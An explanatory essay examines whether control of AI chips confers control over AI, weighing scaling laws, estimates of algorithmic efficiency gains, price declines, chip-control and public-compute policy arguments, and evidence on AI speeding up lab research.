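# Is compute the binding source of AI power when algorithms keep getting more efficient?

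## What does it mean to say that compute is the binding source of AI power?

Compute, short for computing power, means the computing work that AI chips do, or the stock of chips that can do it. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of these chips, and running one for a large public takes thousands. Many people conclude that whoever controls compute controls AI. Some of them want governments to track chips and keep them from certain buyers, while others want governments to distribute chips to universities, small companies and countries that have few. Vipra and Myers West (2023) noticed early that people with quite different aims were turning to compute as the way to achieve them, in *Computational Power and AI*, a guide for the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank critical of the big technology companies. Both policies assume that controlling compute gives control over AI,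 which is open to doubt because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

### Compute and its uses

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one ingredient of AI, alongside data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model), and the skilled people who combine them.

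Developers use compute to run experiments that test ideas, to train the final model that a company releases, and to run finished models that answer users or do work, which is called inference. The final training run gets most of the public attention, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Inference cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Inference can take a larger share of compute at companies that mostly serve AI to customers. Sastry and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its AI workload.

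A developer with more compute may use it to test more ideas, train a bigger model or serve more people, and these are different advantages. Spending on compute has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Scaling laws

The belief that more compute yields more ability rests largely on scaling laws. These are regularities in how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. For a language model, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and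 corrected the constants:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. This counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the parameters.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. Its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 1.974. With ten times the compute, split evenly between a bigger model and more data, the loss falls to 1.921. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.886. No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.8172 in this formula, so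 the part that can shrink goes from 0.157 to 0.104 to 0.069. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of what remains, so more compute always lowers the loss, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

The pattern is fairly robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main Chinchilla results hold under three different ways of counting the models' parameters. The pattern's implications for ability are less clear. Sastry and colleagues point out that a scaling law predicts loss much better than success at a particular task, which can appear suddenly.

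A scaling law also holds only for a given method. If researchers find a better method, the constants change and a developer can reach the same loss with less compute. Most estimates put this gain in algorithmic efficiency at several-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so a lab can make progress without buying more chips.

### When an input binds

A binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most, because the other inputs cannot readily replace it. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input, with the others held fixed. Compute would be the binding constraint at a hypothetical lab if 1% more compute improved its models by 0.6% on some scale and 1% more researchers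 improved them by 0.2%.

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites press reports that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. A company that budgets sensibly will spend most on the input where a small percentage increase helps most, so this is evidence that compute matters at the margin. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the company lost nine-tenths of its chips.

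Whether compute is the binding source of AI power depends on whether other inputs can replace it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers two possibilities for AI research. Compute and researchers may be substitutes, if a team short of chips can design its experiments more carefully and learn from small ones. Or they may be complements, if promising ideas must eventually be tested in large experiments, however clever the researchers are. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra compute.

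Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the hiring and compute use of four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. When they treated raw compute as the input, they got 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models, they got roughly zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other. Both estimates are weak evidence, because they rest on 27 data points and an assumed fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. Which one is closer to the truth depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

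### Two claims, and three kinds of power

"Whoever controls compute controls AI" combines two claims, that having a lot of compute is necessary for AI power and that it is sufficient. A government that withholds chips from a rival is relying on the first claim, and one that gives chips to its universities is relying on the second. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, a country might be unable to build a leading model without imported chips, and still be unable to build one after the chips arrive because it lacks people who know how.

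All AI needs some compute, but calling compute the binding source of AI power means that AI needs more of it than most actors can get. That is plainly false for some valuable systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, yet its developers trained it with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

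Compute could be sufficient for AI power in the sense that the other ingredients spread on their own. Researchers publish and change jobs, and much of the data is on the internet, so many would-be developers lack only chips. This is more defensible than the claim that compute alone is enough, which hardly anyone makes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that in theory enough compute would carry even naive algorithms past human ability, but the compute they need grows so fast that in practice progress also takes new ideas. Owning chips is also different from building the best models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

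People use the word "power" for at least three things. It can mean having the best model, which is a matter of rank, so one developer can move up only if another moves down. It can mean being able to do a particular thing at all, such as finding flaws in software or designing a pathogen, in which case it makes little difference to the victim whether the attacker's model ranks first or tenth. And it can mean market power, where a company can set terms for the customers and other businesses that depend on it.

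Compute may bind for one of these and not for another. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that any ability appearing at the frontier, meaning in the most capable models of the moment, would probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. If so, restricting chips can delay an ability but can't keep it scarce for long, and no company can keep earning money from a fixed level of ability either. The lead might still go to whoever has the most compute. Heim and colleagues argue that rising efficiency lowers the cost of reaching any given ability, but that the most capable models will probably come from a small number of developers as long as scaling keeps producing better models. A hold on the market also depends on compute for inference, since a company with an excellent model and too few chips to run it has to turn customers away.

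### The case for controlling compute

Sastry and eighteen colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, give four reasons to think that compute is the important input a government can control. Their argument doesn't require compute to be the only input that matters.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, whereas people anywhere can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up their speed, and nobody has a comparable measure of talent. Finally, its supply chain is very concentrated. IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the AI chip market and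 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Sastry and colleagues argue that these handles would let governments see who is building large models, steer compute towards uses they favor, and enforce rules, for instance by limiting how many chips can work together. They acknowledge that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, that some dangerous models may need little of it, and that a state that controls it could abuse that control. Their main argument still holds despite these limitations. If the worst dangers come first from the largest models, a government that monitors large concentrations of chips will be watching the right places.

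Writers on national security put the premise more strongly. Elly Rostoum, in a 2026 commentary for the think tank CEPA, calls compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability" and compares decisions about who gets large numbers of chips to decisions about military bases. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) predicts that access to compute will play a "decisive role" in whether the United States leads in AI. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that a country that hosts data centers can tax them, inspect them and set conditions on their use, while a country that rents AI from abroad may lose access in a crisis, when it needs AI most. They add that hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off, much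 as oil exporters can threaten to cut off oil.

They also concede that a data center Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely Microsoft's, and that Kenya does not automatically control the models inside it. This weakens the claim that compute is sufficient for AI power.

IAPS argues that chips still matter even though developers need fewer of them each year to do the same work, because developers use the efficiency gains to train bigger models and serve more users. It adds that if a chip shortage helped countries by forcing people to be inventive, they would be taxing chip imports, but they are negotiating for more chips. This is a good argument that compute is still important. It is weaker evidence that a government can keep a particular country from gaining a particular AI ability.

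### The case for spreading compute

Vipra and Myers West start from the same scarcity but worry about a different danger. They argue that access to compute shapes who can build AI, what kind they build and who profits. A start-up without a data center has to make a deal with Google, Microsoft or Amazon, or with AI companies tied to them, and these firms also sell their own AI. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies this argument to states, using the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape others' choices without giving them orders.

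The strongest version of the argument is that if a few companies can refuse chips to everyone else, nobody else can build models to rival theirs, and outsiders will struggle even to check what the companies claim about their models. Compute appeals to regulators because people can be denied access to it, but on this view that also makes it dangerous for a few private companies to control it. If many owners held chips, no single one could shut the others out.

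*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) adds an economic reason. Universities and nonprofits produce knowledge that everyone can use and nobody pays for, so they can't outbid companies for chips, and the paper argues that governments should fill the gap. Several governments have started. The European Union's EuroHPC program has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and gives researchers free time on its supercomputers, and China is building a national network that treats compute as a utility. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, has the equivalent of roughly 5,000 H100s. That is about one four-thousandth of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI puts at around 20 million H100 equivalents.

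The American program has another problem besides its size. Vipra and Myers West cite criticism that it would probably have to license capacity from the big cloud companies, which would send public money to the firms whose position it was meant to weaken. They lean towards antitrust remedies, such as separating cloud businesses from chip design or requiring that software written for one company's chips can run on another's. They want to spread control over compute; a university that rents its chips from Microsoft can use them, but Microsoft can still cut it off.

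## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A cluster of 5,000 H100s, the size of America's public pilot, can produce more capable AI over time because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines this gain to include better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. The speed of the gain strongly affects how long chip controls work. Denying a rival chips could keep a dangerous ability out of its reach for a generation if the compute needed halved every ten years, but only briefly if it halved every two months.

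### Measuring the gain

If we plot capability against training compute, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase in compute, the models that one developer trains by one method at different sizes lie on a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, because the new models reach each level of capability with less compute. The distance it moves is the efficiency gain, assuming the new line is parallel to the old one. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, and no single number describes it.

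Nobody can observe these lines directly. For each released model, researchers have a date, some measure of ability and sometimes an estimate of training compute.

One way to estimate the rate is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through them. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10^25 FLOP one January and 10^24 the next, the requirement fell tenfold in a year. The method is easy to understand and makes few assumptions, but each line is based on only a handful of models. Anson Ho shows how badly this can go wrong in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, which performed about as well and had taken roughly five times as much training compute. The method would treat that as a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 5^12, or about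 240 million, in a year.

The other way is to write down an equation that links compute, ability and time, and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by combining 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope k measures how much capability rises as compute grows, and b measures the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same method at several sizes within each family. The average k across the three families was 0.168. Using that value to calculate b for the other models shows that b rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier.

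On these numbers, ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39, to a model's capability. A year of better methods adds 0.297 with no extra compute. To get 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9. So the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 2.9 × 10^23 the year after.

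The answer depends heavily on k, the slope relating capability to compute. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies roughly a twentyfold gain. The gain is larger with the lower slope because if compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to discard it.

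### The estimates

The most quoted estimate is older and comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three. The original paper's 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) probably takes its range of two to six from this interval, since it attributes the range to a 2024 study.

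The threefold-a-year figure is best treated as an estimate of past progress rather than the current rate. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its data ended before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looks at more recent models, from 2023 to 2025, and gets much higher numbers. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper uses the line-drawing method at a range of capability levels. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average that Scher weighted by judgment falls about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year.

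Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. It is probably faster than the progress from better methods at the frontier, because a follower knows the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is the relevant rate for someone who wants a particular capability and doesn't care about rank.

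*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses something closer to a controlled experiment, a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants race to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset using eight H100s. Each record comes with a description of what the winner changed. Gundlach found an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or 2.2-fold after adding a rough allowance for better data. These numbers are low, but the contest has no post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions), and a model this small can't show gains that appear only at scale.

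Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, pooled four estimates of different kinds and found that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 2.5-fold a year. One of the four estimates, which counts only efficiency gains that are the same at every scale, is about 9% a year.

Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and the 2025 studies, surveyed most of this literature in the essay for Epoch AI. Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting all training compute, but acknowledged that the guess might have been different on another day.

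| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores and training compute, slope from Llama models | about 6× | 1× to 50× across the Llama families |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, forecast for the next year) |
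| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, 2019–2026 | 1.6×, or 2.2× with better data | none given |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | about 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Judgment from the literature | about 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The main problem is a lack of data. Companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, so researchers work with the models for which outsiders can estimate it. The slope behind the sixfold figure comes from just twelve Llama models. In Scher's results, the compute needed for one capability level falls 30,000-fold a year, which is not credible and is a good reason to prefer the median to the average.

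Developers also differ in skill, but the 2024 study assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal. Unequal skill is also the natural explanation for GPT-5 and Grok 4. xAI probably spent more compute than a model of that quality required, which is more likely than OpenAI discovering a fivefold improvement in a month.

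Post-training also complicates the measurement of progress, whether a study uses loss or benchmark scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists as one drawback of pretraining loss that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A study that uses loss therefore misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, which can be a lot. One estimate that Anson Ho cites puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Benchmark scores do reflect post-training, but if the compute estimate leaves out that stage, the model appears to have needed less compute than it did.

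Developers also tune models to the benchmarks people watch, and a model can improve on those without improving equally at everything else. This inflates any rate estimated from benchmark scores. Anson Ho thinks the effect is real but fairly small, because models apply much of what they learn to other tasks.

Ho also checks whether a tenfold yearly gain is plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the methods behind the later model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Better data may explain much of the gap, but Ho isn't sure it explains enough. Comparing GPT-3 directly with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gives a lower estimate, a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

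The evidence is poor but still of some use. The lowest estimates all leave out something important, usually post-training or better data. The highest describe catch-up over a short period and depend on a few models and subjective weights. The general rate seems most likely to be between threefold and tenfold a year, with catch-up near the top of that range or above it. None of these numbers is reliable enough to base a policy on by itself.

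### Compute and price

The dollar cost of reaching a given capability usually falls faster than the compute required. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to $50,000 to train the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672, a drop of about seventyfold. In Gundlach's breakdown, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about ten, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations. The remaining factor of a little over two probably came from keeping the chips busier. Only the threefold saving in operations is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

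The price of using a finished model is an even less direct measure of training compute, because it also falls when engineers learn to run models more cheaply and when companies cut their margins or sell at a loss. Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions. A reasoning model may reach a given score with less training, but it writes out pages of working for each answer, and the higher cost of inference offsets some of the saving.

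Epoch AI has the best-known figure for this price. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. According to the summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop and much faster than the average.

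The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive, in which case part of the early fall is a shrinking profit margin.

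Other ways of measuring price give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the decline was about 3.2-fold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, as Tadepalli reports.

The sharpest contrast comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a market-wide price index of the kind statisticians use for computers, adjusted for each model's capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by only about 40% a year, and it did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but this doesn't refute Epoch AI's result, because Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's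 list of the cheapest.

Zhu and Roodman mostly measure different things. New models tend to cost about as much as the ones they replace but do more, so a customer who always wants a recent, capable model sees modest savings. Savings are something like Epoch's 13-fold for a customer who wants one fixed job done and always switches to the cheapest model that can do it, as someone who wants AI for a single dangerous purpose would.

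### If the rates held

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year and nothing else changed, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years and 10^23 in a little over six. At tenfold a year, the same reductions would take one year and three years. At 60-fold, they would take seven months and twenty months.

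Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute become less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers estimates of this decline from threefold to 60-fold a year. It argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and controlling AI through compute would be hopeless.

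A card that performs 10^14 operations a second can do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. By rough arithmetic, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, that would be enough to match today's 10^26 FLOP capability in a bit over nine years. At tenfold a year it would take four and a half years, and at 60-fold two and a half, so the rate makes a large difference to what a government could do in the meantime. The real dates would be later, since one card has too little memory to train a large model in the ordinary way, and nobody knows whether gains like these can continue for a decade.

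The companies with the most chips can use better methods too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and on a logarithmic scale the extra chips account for about 60% of that growth. If efficiency improves tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold and the chips account for about 40%. So whether chips or methods have contributed more to progress depends on which rate is right. Anson Ho observes in a February 2026 essay that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is evidence that methods contributed more. But dividing the credit this way assumes that researchers would have found the same improvements without all the extra compute.

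## Does finding better algorithms itself take compute?

Researchers might not have found today's methods without a growing supply of chips. Some methods help substantially only in large training runs, so a developer with few chips gets little from them. Researchers may also need a lot of compute to tell which methods work. The evidence for both points is decent but limited. Much of the debate is now about what happens when AI systems do the research.

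### Methods that pay off at scale

The most direct test comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which inventions were responsible. They ran ablations, replacing one component of a small modern model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

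Most components had a surprisingly small effect on efficiency. A newer way of telling the model where each word sits in a text improved it by 44%, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved it by 17%. The two largest gains, each a little under twofold, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range and from using a better rule for adjusting the parameters. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results suggests that undoing four of the changes together should reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but when the team undid them, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33.

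The ablations account for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for changes the team didn't test add less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to transformers replacing LSTMs. An LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The team trained both at a range of sizes. To match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times as much. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, a change in method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run.

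The team fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to match the improvement in loss. The transformer's advantage therefore grows 2.44-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Over eight such increases, it rises from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to nearly 8,000 at 10^23. The paper extends the calculation to 2 × 10^23 FLOP and adds a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, bringing the total to about 21,400.

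The other scale-dependent change is training smaller models on more data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. Together the two changes account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Some of the yearly efficiency gain that researchers credit to new ideas may come from using more compute. Suppose a lab invents nothing and trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute each year. Its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

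The estimate is not very reliable. The team trained no LSTM with more than 10^17 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 lies at least five orders of magnitude beyond the data. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The result is also very sensitive to the scaling exponents. The paper's latest revision lowers the estimated gain by 2023 to 3,360-fold and shows that it could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the gap between the two exponents is off by a quarter. Gundlach and colleagues add that LSTMs might scale better if anyone spent years tuning them, as people have with transformers. The largest training runs have also probably passed 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the scale to which the paper extrapolates.

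The direction of the result is easier to believe, because the gap widens within the measured range. If it holds, algorithmic progress has helped the biggest developers more than small ones, as the paper argues. A university with a modest cluster can copy the transformer, but it gets only the part of the gain available at that cluster's scale.

Cunningham and colleagues work out what an extreme version would mean. The usual assumption is that capability C equals the quality of the algorithms A times training compute T. They consider this instead:

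C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T both start at 100, so C is 10,000. If researchers make the algorithms ten times better, the usual formula raises C to 100,000, but the second formula leaves it at 10,000 because the improvement adds nothing until training compute catches up.

But they also point out that researchers may have developed methods suited to large training runs because they expected training runs to get larger. If nobody had been able to get more chips, the same researchers would have looked for methods that worked with the chips they had, and might have found some. We can't tell how hard that would have been from a period in which compute grew every year.

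Better data could also weaken the link between efficiency and scale. Training compute barely grew over the past year, and Ho thinks data explains that year's progress better than scale-dependent methods do. But he notes that better data might help large models more than small ones.

### What laboratories use their compute for

A method that works at any scale may still take a lot of compute to find. According to Epoch AI, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to research and development outside the final training runs, such as scaling experiments, basic research and producing synthetic data (training material generated by models).

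These figures are estimates because OpenAI has not explained how it separates training from research. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for models OpenAI released or announced between about March 2024 and March 2025, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and subtracted it from the total. Even if those runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would make up only a fifth of research and development compute.

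Labs spend this much on experiments because a small test can make an idea look either better or worse than it would at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite happened with multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs. Epoch AI recounts that its inventors tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was hardly a problem, and its value became obvious only when models grew. Finding out that the technique was important took far more compute than the very small amount needed to invent it.

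*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the best evidence on the other side. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. The compute in the largest training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year, so big labs have enough compute for more of these discoveries over time. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

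That conclusion may be too optimistic about innovation on a small budget. A list of methods used in finished models leaves out the failed experiments, which a lab also has to pay for. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can skip some experiments by watching what works for the leaders, but it can't do that for a method nobody has tried.

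Outsiders may soon no longer have to guess how AI labs allocate their compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish this allocation and the share of their research done by AI. It also gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own compute allocation. Anthropic estimates, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

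### Research labor and research compute

If AI can do the work of researchers, a lab can greatly increase its research labor without hiring anyone. How much this helps depends on whether the lab also needs more compute to test the AI's ideas.

A simple way to model this is to write the pace of algorithmic progress P as a function of research labor R and research compute K. Tadepalli uses a version from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research:

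P = R^0.55 × K^0.45

Labor here includes AI labor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold increase in productivity would mean the company would be just as happy to give up its AI tools if, in exchange, every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. This is a much stronger claim than that people write four times as much code.

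With ten times the labor and the same compute, P rises to 10^0.55 times its old level, or about 3.5 times. To double the pace, a lab would need 3.5 times the labor. In this formula, scarce compute slows progress but never caps it, since enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips.

That feature is an assumption. The formula fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, at exactly 1. A more general formula, known as a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), allows other values:

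P = (0.55 × R^ρ + 0.45 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes P = 1 / (0.55/R + 0.45/K). Setting R to 10 and K to 1 gives 1/0.505, or about 2. If K stays at 1, P can't exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, however large R becomes. Near that limit, the lab has far more ideas than it can test, and more researchers would only add to the untested ideas.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10× labor, same compute | Pace with 100× labor, same compute | Upper limit |
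|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 3.5× | 12.6× | none |
| 2.58 | 5.1× | 41× | none |

The top and bottom rows of the table roughly match two estimates by Whitfill and Wu, who used the same four companies for both but measured research compute differently. A hundredfold increase in research labor would speed up progress about 41-fold under one estimate and not at all under the other.

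The elasticity probably isn't constant. A lab with twice as many good researchers can cut waste, stop hopeless experiments early and get more out of small ones, but it presumably can't get by on a hundredth of the experiments per idea. So the 0.55 and 0.45 formula may be reasonable for a twofold or threefold speed-up but much too generous for a hundredfold one.

The weights are also uncertain. If labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and they spend several times as much on research compute as on researchers, then the weight on labor should be well below 0.55. With a weight of 0.2 and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labor would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

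### The acceleration at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff from the AI evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

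Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main measurement of a 1.9-times speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

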